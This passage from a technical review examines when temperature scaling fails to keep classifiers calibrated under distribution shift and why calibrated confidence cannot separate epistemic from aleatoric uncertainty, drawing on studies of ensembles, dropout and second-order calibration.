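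$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log(0.76/0.24)}{0.63}\right) \approx 0.86.$$

The error has grown from 1 point to 11 points. The table also shows a milder shift for the same network, and a second network that is overconfident on familiar inputs.

| Network | Inputs | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident, $T = 0.63$ | familiar | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
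| Underconfident, $T = 0.63$ | mild shift | 85% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 7 | 3 |
| Underconfident, $T = 0.63$ | stronger shift | 75% | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1 | 11 |
| Overconfident, $T = 1.34$ | familiar | 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | 0 |
| Overconfident, $T = 1.34$ | shifted | 70% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 20 | 14 |

Temperature scaling lowers the overconfident network's confidence, which is also too high on the shifted inputs, so the correction is in the right direction but too small. Lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.70 would take a temperature of 2.6.

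Suppose a group of inputs shares one confidence level and scaling raises it. Scaling then reduces calibration error if accuracy on those inputs is above the midpoint between the old and new confidence, and increases the error if accuracy is below it. When scaling lowers confidence, the reverse holds. In the example, scaling raises confidence from 0.76 to 0.86, so it helps only if accuracy is above 81%.

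Scaling can therefore worsen calibration even when the uncorrected network is still underconfident on the shifted inputs. If accuracy on those inputs were 78%, the uncorrected network would be underconfident by 2 points and the scaled one overconfident by 8. This would explain why scaling worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-A, where the uncorrected model was still underconfident. The advertising result may have a similar cause. If that network was slightly underconfident on ordinary data, its fitted temperature would have been below 1, and scaling would have added to the overconfidence caused by the random replacements.

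### When an overconfident network becomes more so

Most of the evidence on overconfident networks matches the last row of the table. In *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (2023), Hekler, Brinker and Buettner tested networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The training images came from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland, and one test set contained 830 images from a hospital in New York. They kept only predictions above a given confidence, as a clinic might if it sent the rest to a dermatologist.

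Without correction, a 34-layer residual network made 760 predictions with confidence above 0.80, and 72.6% of them were right. After temperature scaling, it made 540, and 75.2% were right. A calibrated network would have been right more than 80% of the time. At a threshold of 0.95, scaling cut the number of predictions from 666 to 130 and raised their accuracy from 74.3% to 83.8%, still at least 11 points below that of a calibrated network.

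Because there are only two classes, the clinic could have selected the same 540 predictions by setting a stricter threshold on the uncorrected confidence. The share of images showing melanoma also changed, from half of the validation images to 26% of those from New York, and this may account for part of the remaining overconfidence.

A subtler shift occurs when a known class includes kinds of object missing from the training data. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise broad classes such as "dog" or "fungus" from some of their subtypes, then tested the networks on other subtypes. The broad labels are still right, and the photographs are of normal quality. One dataset, taken from ImageNet, had 383 seen subtypes and 3,872 unseen ones across 25 classes. Another used 25 biological orders as classes, with 3,427 species seen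 in training and as many unseen.

The table gives results in percentage points for a 50-layer residual network. The researchers fitted the temperature on held-out images of seen subtypes.

| Dataset | Subtypes | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | seen | 91.0 | 93.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet classes | unseen | 60.7 | 82.3 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
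| Biological orders | seen | 76.2 | 86.6 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Biological orders | unseen | 63.6 | 82.9 | 19.3 | 8.3 |

Temperature scaling more than halved the error on unseen species but removed less than a fifth of it on unseen ImageNet subtypes. The results differed because each temperature was fitted to familiar data. The species network was overconfident by 10 points on familiar species, so its temperature was 1.65. The ImageNet network was overconfident by only about 2 points on familiar subtypes, so its temperature was 1.2. The ImageNet network had more overconfidence to correct on unseen subtypes, but this did not affect the fit.

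Confidence also falls less on new subtypes than on visibly damaged images. Su and colleagues corrupted images of the seen ImageNet subtypes until accuracy fell as much as it had on unseen ones. Confidence fell by 18.6 points on the corrupted images, but by only 10.8 on the unseen subtypes. Tests on blurred or noisy images may therefore overstate how well calibration holds up when the content of the images changes.

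They also fitted a temperature directly to the unseen subtypes, using labels that an engineer would not have. The best temperatures, about 2 to 3, reduced the ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised it on seen subtypes to about 10. Using a separate temperature for each group would require knowing which inputs come from unseen subtypes, and confidence separates the two groups poorly, with an AUROC of 72% for the ImageNet classes and 56% for the biological orders.

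Even the best single temperature for unseen subtypes is a compromise across classes with very different accuracy and calibration error. The training data included 117 subtypes of dog, and the network classified unseen dog subtypes correctly 96% of the time, with an ECE of 2.2 points. For big cats, with only three subtypes in the training data, accuracy on unseen subtypes was 5% and ECE was 81 points.

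Su and colleagues trained these networks from scratch. When they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead, the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points, so broader training evidently helps, though it did not remove the problem.

### Satellite images under cloud

Temperature scaling can also have almost no effect on average. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its features for four tasks, such as recognising types of land use. They fitted a temperature on 400 clear images per task, then added synthetic cloud and shadow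 to the test images at five levels of severity.

At the middle severity, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders trained on satellite images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on everyday photographs.

On clear images, the average ECE was only 0.034 for one group and 0.038 for the other. There was little to correct, so most of the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1, and a temperature close to 1 barely changes a model's confidence on any image, cloudy or clear.

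Some individual encoders changed more than the averages, in both directions. Scaling lowered the ECE by 0.066 for the Prithvi encoder, from about 0.59, and raised it by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny, from about 0.09. These two had the highest ECEs on clear images, at 0.062 and 0.064 respectively. One would expect these opposite responses if Prithvi was overconfident on clear images and Swin-Tiny was underconfident. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated of the 16 encoders under this much cloud, and scaling removed much of its advantage.

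The alternatives also had problems. An ensemble of five linear classifiers on the same encoder helped in many cases, but at the highest severity it raised Prithvi's ECE by 0.027. Its members all receive the same features, so their predictions can differ less than those of the separately trained networks of 2019. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

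### How much temperature a shift requires

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives the effect of the shift mathematically for a simple kind of graph network, rather than measuring it as in the experiments above. A graph network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

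Take two equally common classes, and let $t$ be the logit of the positive class minus that of the negative one. Suppose $t$ follows a normal distribution with variance $s^2$, whose mean is $m$ for positive nodes and $-m$ for negative ones. If the network predicts the positive class at some $t > 0$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid t) = \frac{e^{-(t-m)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(t-m)^2/2s^2} + e^{-(t+m)^2/2s^2}} = \sigma(\kappa t), \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}.$$

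The network's confidence is $\sigma(t)$, so it is calibrated if $\kappa = 1$, overconfident if $\kappa < 1$ and underconfident if $\kappa > 1$. The ideal temperature is $1/\kappa$.

In this model, a calibrated network always becomes overconfident when its node features become noisier. The noise raises $s^2$ without changing $m$, so $\kappa$ falls below 1. If $s^2$ doubles, $\kappa$ becomes 0.5 and the ideal temperature becomes 2. A prediction with a confidence of 0.90 is then right only 75% of the time. The noise also spreads the values of $t$ further from zero, so average confidence rises as accuracy falls.

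Other shifts can make a model either overconfident or underconfident. Neighbours' features are useful when linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. Suppose 80% of links in the original graph join nodes of the same class, and the features have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. If the share falls to 70% in a new graph, Bahi's formula gives $\kappa = 0.59$ and an ideal temperature of 1.7. If it rises to 90%, $\kappa$ is 1.6 and the ideal temperature is 0.62. Predictions with a confidence of 0.90 are right about 79% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second. In simulations, the formula's ideal temperatures had a correlation of 0.99 with the best temperatures Bahi found using labels.

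The formula assumes a linear network and normally distributed features, but Bahi also tested five real graphs with noise added to their features. The table gives the ECE without correction, with a temperature fitted on the original data, and with the ideal temperature, fitted using labels from the shifted data.

| Graph | Uncorrected | Original temperature | Ideal temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
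| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The original temperature improved calibration on four graphs and worsened it on roman-empire. Before any noise was added, the network for roman-empire was underconfident by 7 points, which is corrected with a temperature below 1, but with the strongest noise it was overconfident by 57 points. The network for minesweeper was already overconfident by 7 points before the noise, so its correction went in the right direction.

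Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, could calibrate all five graphs, at least on average, but that number is hard to find without labels. Bahi tried to set it by estimating the network's accuracy from its outputs. On amazon-ratings, the estimate was 81% but the true accuracy was 38%, and the resulting temperature raised the ECE to 0.432.

### When a validation temperature carries over

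$T_v$ is the temperature fitted on validation data, and $T_s$ is the temperature that would best fit the shifted data. Calibration under shift depends mainly on where $T_v$ lies relative to 1 and $T_s$.

- If $T_v$ is close to $T_s$, the correction transfers. This requires a given logit gap to mean roughly the same accuracy as before, as it seems to have done for the questions graph.
- If $T_v$ is above 1 and $T_s$ is higher still, the correction helps but falls short. The networks tested on unseen subtypes are the clearest case, with $T_v$ between 1.2 and 1.7 and $T_s$ between 2 and 3.
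- If $T_v$ is below 1 and $T_s$ is above 1, the correction does harm, because it raises confidence that is already too high. This is the likely explanation for roman-empire.
- If both are below 1 but $T_v$ is lower, the correction overshoots. A small overshoot still leaves the network better calibrated than before, and a large one leaves it worse.

An engineer knows the validation temperature $T_v$ but needs labelled shifted data to find $T_s$, the best temperature for the shifted inputs. Most of the shifts in these experiments made networks more confident relative to their accuracy, which raises $T_s$. A $T_v$ above 1 is therefore usually safe to keep, though it is probably too low. If $T_v$ is below 1, scaling may make calibration worse on shifted inputs.

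Calibration error on familiar data is a much poorer guide to calibration under shift. Lehmann and colleagues ranked their 16 encoders by ECE on clear images and again on images with medium-severity cloud. The rank correlation between the two lists (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.07.

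## Why calibrated confidence does not measure epistemic uncertainty

Suppose a classifier trained only on photographs of cats and dogs gives each class 50% for two pictures. One shows an animal in near darkness, and people who know both animals well are evenly split on which it is. The other is a sharp photograph of a toaster, unlike anything in the training data. The uncertainty about the dark picture is aleatoric, because more training photographs wouldn't settle the label. The uncertainty about the toaster is epistemic, because it comes from a gap in the training data.

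The probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, and temperature scaling can't tell the pictures apart because its output depends only on those probabilities. Dividing the logits by $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{1/T}}$$

Two inputs with equal predicted probabilities before temperature scaling also have equal probabilities after it, whatever the temperature. The same is true of any other calibration map that uses only those probabilities.

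A single distribution over labels cannot represent uncertainty about that distribution itself. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore counts all the entropy of a model that outputs only one distribution as aleatoric and sets its epistemic uncertainty to 0. Ulmer and Cinà cite a similar result by Mukhoti and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that the output distribution of one network is not enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

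### Averaging over plausible models

The Bayesian approach keeps many models instead of one. Many settings of a network's weights $w$ fit the training data $D$ about equally well, and Bayes' rule gives each setting a probability $p(w \mid D)$. The prediction for an input $x$ is the average over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers average over a sample of $M$ models. The sample can be a deep ensemble or repeated passes through one network with dropout switched on. Deep ensembles take a lot of computation to train, so they usually have only five to ten members. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that so few members give a coarse approximation.

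If $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected entropy, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty about the label that would remain, on average, if we knew which ensemble member was right. The mutual information, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, is the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean prediction. It also equals the information we would expect to gain about which member is right by learning the true label. If all members make the same prediction, learning the label gives us no information about which one is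 right, so the mutual information is 0.

Here are three inputs to an ensemble of four cat-and-dog classifiers, with entropy in bits.

| Members' probabilities for "dog" | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, every ensemble member has learned that pictures like this one could show either animal. In the bottom row, each member is certain, and half of them must be wrong. Fitting a temperature to the ensemble's average prediction uses only the second column, where all three inputs have the same value, so it cannot distinguish them.

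### A model can have either property without the other

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with coins. A model may give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because there are two equally common types of coin with opposite biases and it can't tell them apart. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, because half the tosses come up heads.

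As in the earlier example with common and rare inputs, calibration constrains only the average true probability across inputs with the same confidence score. The true probabilities of individual inputs can still vary around that average, and this variation is the model's remaining error, called the grouping loss.

An ensemble's disagreement can also be informative when its confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose all four members give familiar inputs a confidence of 0.80, and 95% of the answers are right. For an unfamiliar object, three members give the predicted class 0.99 and one gives it 0.23, which also averages 0.80. The averaged confidence is off by 15 points on the familiar inputs and doesn't distinguish them from the object. But the mutual information is 0 for the familiar inputs and 0.47 bits for the object, so a detector using it would separate them. Fitting a temperature to the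 average gives $T = 0.47$, which corrects the confidence on the familiar inputs but also raises it to 0.95 on the object.

Better calibration does not always improve how well a network's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods of estimating uncertainty, most of them on ImageNet. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the plain network's ECE but did not improve this ranking.

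Disagreement among an ensemble's members can be used to check calibration more closely. Suppose that among inputs with an average confidence of 0.80, the model is right 90% of the time when its members agree and 60% of the time when they don't. If agreement is twice as common as disagreement, overall accuracy is 80%, and the model meets the ordinary definition of calibration on these inputs. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a stricter condition, epistemic calibration, which this model would fail. It requires the average confidence to match accuracy separately for every distribution of predictions that the model can output.

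Checking epistemic calibration requires only one label per input. However, the check tests whether the average is right at each level of disagreement, not whether the amount of disagreement is right.

### Why two labels are better than one

Second-order calibration does concern the size. Take two classes, and let $p(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ is positive, for example the share of doctors who would say that an X-ray shows a bone in need of a cast. A second-order calibrated model outputs a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. Among the inputs that it doesn't distinguish from one another, $p(x)$ really does have mean $m$ and variance $v$. The uncertainty about a single label then splits as follows:

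$$m(1-m) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(x)(1-p(x))\bigr] + v$$

The expectation is the average aleatoric uncertainty in the group. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses this identity to justify reading $v$ as epistemic uncertainty when the model is second-order calibrated.

Ordinary labelled data, with one label per input, can't show whether $v$ is right. The X-ray example comes from *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024), which considers a large group of scans that all get a prediction of 50%. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are "yes" in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they often disagree in the first case and rarely in the second.

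| Labels | All scans ambiguous | Half clearly yes, half clearly no |
|---|---|---|
| yes and yes | 25% | 50% |
| one of each | 50% | 0% |
| no and no | 25% | 50% |

The variance can be calculated from these figures. Two independent labels for scan $x$ are both "yes" with probability $p(x)^2$, and the average of $p(x)^2$ over the group is $m^2 + v$. So

$$v = \Pr(\text{yes and yes}) - m^2,$$

which is 0 when all the scans are ambiguous and 0.25 when none are. If 32% of the pairs were "yes and yes", $v$ would be 0.07, and the model's 50% would typically be about 26 points away from the true share of doctors.

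Ahdritz and colleagues turn this into a post-hoc method. An engineer groups inputs by the predictions of an ordinary trained classifier and collects $k$ independent labels for each input in a calibration set. For each group, the engineer stores the whole distribution of label combinations instead of just the average. Two labels per input are enough to estimate aleatoric uncertainty if it is measured by $4p(1-p)$, a multiple of the variance of a single label. Entropy needs more labels because it is not a polynomial in $p$.

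On CIFAR-10H, which adds at least 50 human labels to each CIFAR-10 test image, the method's estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as $k$ increased, with a clear gain beyond $k = 2$. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in close crops, and people found them easy to label. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that people had labelled differently.

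Some methods applied after training can avoid the limits of temperature scaling by using extra information from labels, but they can need a lot of labels. A theorem by Ahdritz and colleagues covers the case where each input has two labels. It guarantees, with 95% probability, an error of at most 0.1 in their distance measure if each group has about 1,000 inputs for two classes, 8,200 for ten, or 69 million for 1,000. Smaller samples may work in practice, but some outcomes, such as whether a particular patient died, can't be labelled twice.

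### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson and colleagues use pairs of labels during training. Their model predicts the label that one expert will give, and then predicts a second expert's label after seeing the first. If the model already knows how experts divide on an input, the first label tells it nothing new. If it doesn't know, the first label is useful, and the size of the change in its prediction measures what it was missing. For a response $y$, the variance is

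$$v(y) = p(y)\,\bigl[\,p(y \mid \text{first expert said } y) - p(y)\,\bigr].$$

For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.50 and raise it to 0.64 after seeing one "yes". Then $v = 0.50 \times 0.14 = 0.07$, the same as in the group of scans where 32% of pairs were "yes and yes".

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated at predicting pairs exactly when its mean and variance are second-order calibrated. The result also gives a guaranteed interval for the true probability. If the variance $v$ is 0.0005, the true probability lies within 10 percentage points of the prediction for at least 95% of such inputs. If $v$ is 0.07, the 95% interval is wider than the range from 0 to 1, so it does not narrow down the true probability.

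One experiment on CIFAR-10H compared the variance that each of several methods predicted with the squared difference between its probabilities and the distribution of human labels. A harder version of the task added extra classes and scrambled the central pixels so that the networks would fit poorly. SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. The figures are sums over the classes.

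| Method | Task | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, using $p(1-p)$ | standard | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble of eight | standard | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| SNGP | standard | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.02 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | standard | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.02 |
| Single network, using $p(1-p)$ | harder | 0.682 | 0.161 | 0.07 |
| Ensemble of eight | harder | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.03 |
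| SNGP | harder | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.06 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | harder | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.04 |

Only the network trained on pairs predicted its own error well on both tasks. The single network overestimated its error because $p(1-p)$ counts all uncertainty as epistemic. All four methods had a low ECE on the standard task, so ECE did not show which variance estimate was reliable.

The method also works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number", with the early digits appearing most often. When they asked about digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, it assigned a probability of 0.2% to one statement that the digit is seven. This figure alone is hard to interpret because any correct answer can be worded in many ways. When the same statement was included in the prompt as a first answer, its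 probability rose to 2.4%. The ratio of the first probability to the second, 0.09, shows that the model was guessing, because the ratio would be close to 1 for a digit it had learned.

The ratio can't exceed 1 in a calibrated model, but in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the first answer was garbled and unlike anything in the training data. Like ordinary calibration, second-order calibration holds only on average over the distribution that supplied the labels. Suppose most pictures that get 50% from the cat-and-dog classifier are dark ones that people disagree about. Pairs of labels would correctly give that group a variance near 0. If the model puts the toaster in the same group, the toaster also gets a variance near 0, and the system reports the uncertainty about it as aleatoric. Ahdritz and colleagues list OOD detection as an open question.

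### Temperatures fitted to human disagreement

Ordinary temperature scaling can misjudge aleatoric uncertainty as well. Validation labels are often majority votes. If 60% of people call a picture a cat, the label is "cat", and a model that predicts these labels correctly can give "cat" a probability close to 1. A user who wants to know what share of people would say "cat" needs 0.60.

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the difference in nine experiments, using three image networks on CIFAR-10H and three small language models on each half of ChaosNLI. ChaosNLI contains pairs of sentences, with 100 human judgements per pair on whether one sentence follows from the other. Dogah fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the full distribution of human labels, then compared the predictions at each temperature with human labels on other examples.

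The temperature fitted to majority labels was too low in all nine experiments. For images, the better temperature was about 1.3 times as high, and using it improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. For sentences, it was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high, and the improvement was 0.045 to 0.134. Isotonic regression had the same problem in every experiment.

Disagreement between people is probably not the only cause of the larger gaps. On one half of ChaosNLI, the temperature fitted to human labels also reduced one model's ECE against *majority* labels, from 0.241 to 0.041. The original temperature was therefore wrong for these sentences even when measured against majority labels, perhaps because the sentences are more ambiguous than the validation examples. The other half provides better evidence that matching human labels can conflict with calibration against majority labels. For the same type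 of model on that half, the temperature fitted to human labels improved the Brier score against human labels from 0.184 to 0.140 but raised the ECE against majority labels from 0.091 to 0.130.

An engineer who has labels from several people for each image can make a classifier's probabilities match human disagreement more closely, but this improves only the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. A model that correctly gives 50% to a picture too dark for people to agree on may still give 50% to a picture of a toaster, which it was never trained to classify.

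### Doubts about epistemic estimates

The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer. In the tests on CIFAR-10H, the ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, from 0.053 to 0.148, while its predicted variance stayed at 0.014 and its ECE did not change. The members had the same architecture and training data, so they probably had the same gaps in what they learned. Johnson and colleagues found a similar problem on a toy dataset with many training examples, where the members of an ensemble converged on the same wrong answer in a region that none of them could fit. Mutual information measures disagreement between the sampled models, so it misses any error they share.

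Ulmer and Cinà proved that mutual information levels off far from the training data instead of continuing to rise. Ensembles are still useful in practice, and they stayed better calibrated than temperature-scaled networks on most of the shifted images described earlier.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi and colleagues split the entropy of predictions from twelve methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, into expected entropy (aleatoric) and mutual information (epistemic). The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet, and was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10. Ranking images by mutual information would therefore give nearly the same order as ranking them by expected entropy.

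Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should correlate somewhat, because ambiguous images are rarer than clear ones in ImageNet and a network has less opportunity to learn about them. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a plain network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

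The Mahalanobis score detected distorted images better than the other methods, and it was unrelated to disagreement between human labellers, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be. However, Mucsányi and colleagues had fitted it using distortions of the same kind and strength as those in the test, and its lead disappeared when they made the distortions one level stronger. The networks were also trained to convergence on large datasets, so the study leaves open whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated better when data are scarce and epistemic uncertainty is higher.

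A deeper objection is that mutual information measures the wrong thing. Wimmer and colleagues compare two states of belief about the probability $p$ that an input is positive. The first represents complete ignorance by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The second represents knowing that the input completely determines the label, so that $p$ is either 0 or 1, but not knowing which.

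| Belief about $p$ | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second model knows more than the first, but its mutual information is more than three times as high. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. A single label would help the second model more, because it would settle the question completely. Mutual information is therefore a sensible guide to which inputs are worth labelling, but it doesn't measure how little a model knows.

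Total uncertainty may not be the sum of its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Before a model has seen any data, its total uncertainty and its epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two are on the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be 0 for the sum to hold, even when the labels are random. The difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is therefore at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

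Their experiments found some of the predicted inconsistencies. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. More data should reduce epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, but in three cases out of four the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also started high and fell. In another test, they trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both methods tested. With a Laplace approximation, the rise was almost entirely in mutual information (the epistemic estimate), whereas with a deep ensemble, expected entropy (the aleatoric estimate) also rose.

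*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al.) argues that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. Such a measure describes doubt about which known label is right, and an unfamiliar object need not cause any. For example, if every plausible cat-and-dog classifier relies on ear shape, they may all label a toaster with two pointed handles a cat.

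These objections apply to particular estimates of epistemic uncertainty, and they don't make calibrated confidence a valid alternative. Disagreement between models is an imperfect signal of epistemic uncertainty, but averaging the models' probabilities removes it.

### Does scaling a dropout network make detection robust?

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic. In *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*, they report that temperature scaling makes a dropout network's uncertainty suitable for "robust detection of out-of-distribution data". A dropout network produces many predictions for each image, so the argument about a single set of probabilities doesn't rule this out.

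In one experiment, each image went through the network 25 times with random noise in the network's layers. The logits from every pass were divided by the same temperature, which was fitted on 5,000 labelled familiar images. The resulting probabilities were then averaged, and the entropy of the average was used as the uncertainty. To test detection, images in a batch of 100 familiar ones were gradually replaced with images from another dataset, and the mean entropy of the batch was recorded at each step. Without temperature scaling, the mean entropy of some networks hardly rose once more than half the batch was unfamiliar, but with scaling it kept rising.

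This test doesn't show whether the network can pick out an unfamiliar image. Doubling every entropy would make the curve twice as steep without changing how the images rank, and Laves and colleagues report no AUROC. The plateau in the curve is also odd, because the expected mean is a straight line if the network processes each image separately and the replacements are random. The plateau must therefore come from the particular images in the batch or from an interaction between them.

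The test also does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the average is the *total* entropy, and Laves and colleagues agree in their published reply to reviewers that it contains both kinds of uncertainty. Scaling each pass before averaging can even hide disagreement. In the ensemble whose members gave 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 without any further learning. The average is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information falls from 0.53 to 0.19.

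Scaling this way can also change the order of inputs even when there are only two classes, which is impossible for a single network. Suppose four passes agree on input A, each with a logit gap of 1.3. On input B, three passes favour one class by 6 and the fourth favours the other by 6.

| Temperature | Confidence on A | Confidence on B | More uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | B |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | A |

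If B is the unfamiliar input, the higher temperature makes detection worse. It could reorder other inputs in a way that improves detection, so only a test on individual images can show which effect is larger.

The results also give reason to doubt that calibration caused the improvement. Laves and colleagues call uncertainty calibrated if the error rate equals the entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A two-class prediction with a confidence of 0.90 and an error rate of 10% is calibrated in the ordinary sense but not under this definition, because its entropy is 0.47 rather than 0.10. One of the clearest improvements in detection came from a network trained on house numbers and tested with CIFAR-10 photographs. For that network, temperature scaling raised the class-by-class version of their calibration error from 2.5% to 5.1%. Penalising confidence during training left that error at 19.7%,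 yet it also made detection look more robust on the same pair of datasets. Higher entropy explains these results better than improved calibration does.

The experiments support two narrower uses. An operator could use a rise in mean entropy to detect that a stream of images has changed, though not to identify the unfamiliar ones. Scaling made it easier to choose a threshold for rejecting doubtful predictions on familiar images, because the error rate then fell almost in proportion as the threshold became stricter. Rejecting the highest-entropy predictions had already reduced errors before scaling, when the entropy was still badly calibrated.

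## Corrections that depend on the input

A fixed temperature gives every input the correction that suited the validation data. Many researchers have therefore tried dividing the logits by a temperature $T(x)$ that varies with the input $x$. The predicted class still doesn't change as long as $T(x)$ is positive. Unless two classes tie for first place, $T(x)$ can be chosen to give any confidence between $1/K$ and 1. The difficulty is choosing it without knowing the label, and the methods differ mainly in the information they add to do so.

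### Temperatures from the logits

The cheapest source of information is the network's own output. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use the rank of an input's confidence. Let $q(x)$ be the share of validation inputs whose confidence is no higher than that of $x$. The temperature is

$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted on the usual labelled validation data. The least confident inputs get a temperature of about $a + b$, and the most confident get $b$.

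On a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100, this gave an ECE of 2.3 points on clean images, compared with 9.4 for ordinary temperature scaling. On the most heavily corrupted images, the ECEs were 9.9 and 29.3. Ordinary temperature scaling was unusually weak on this network, reducing the ECE on clean images only from 10.8 to 9.4, so part of the gain under corruption probably comes from a better fit on clean images.

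Chakraborty and colleagues argue that ranks are more stable than confidence values when inputs shift. But the method ranks each new input against the stored validation confidences, so $q(x)$ is a fixed function of confidence and changes whenever confidence does. A simpler explanation is that corruption lowers confidence on many images, and the method then gives these images a higher temperature.

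The same formula fails when the model assigns high confidence to an unfamiliar input. The input gets a temperature close to $b$, the lowest the formula allows, and if $b$ is below 1, its confidence goes up. With two classes, the method can't change the ranking of inputs by confidence, because the input with the larger logit gap never gets the higher temperature.

Confidence leaves out one thing that the logits contain, which is their overall level. The energy score keeps it:

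$$s(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k} = z_{\max} - \log c(x),$$

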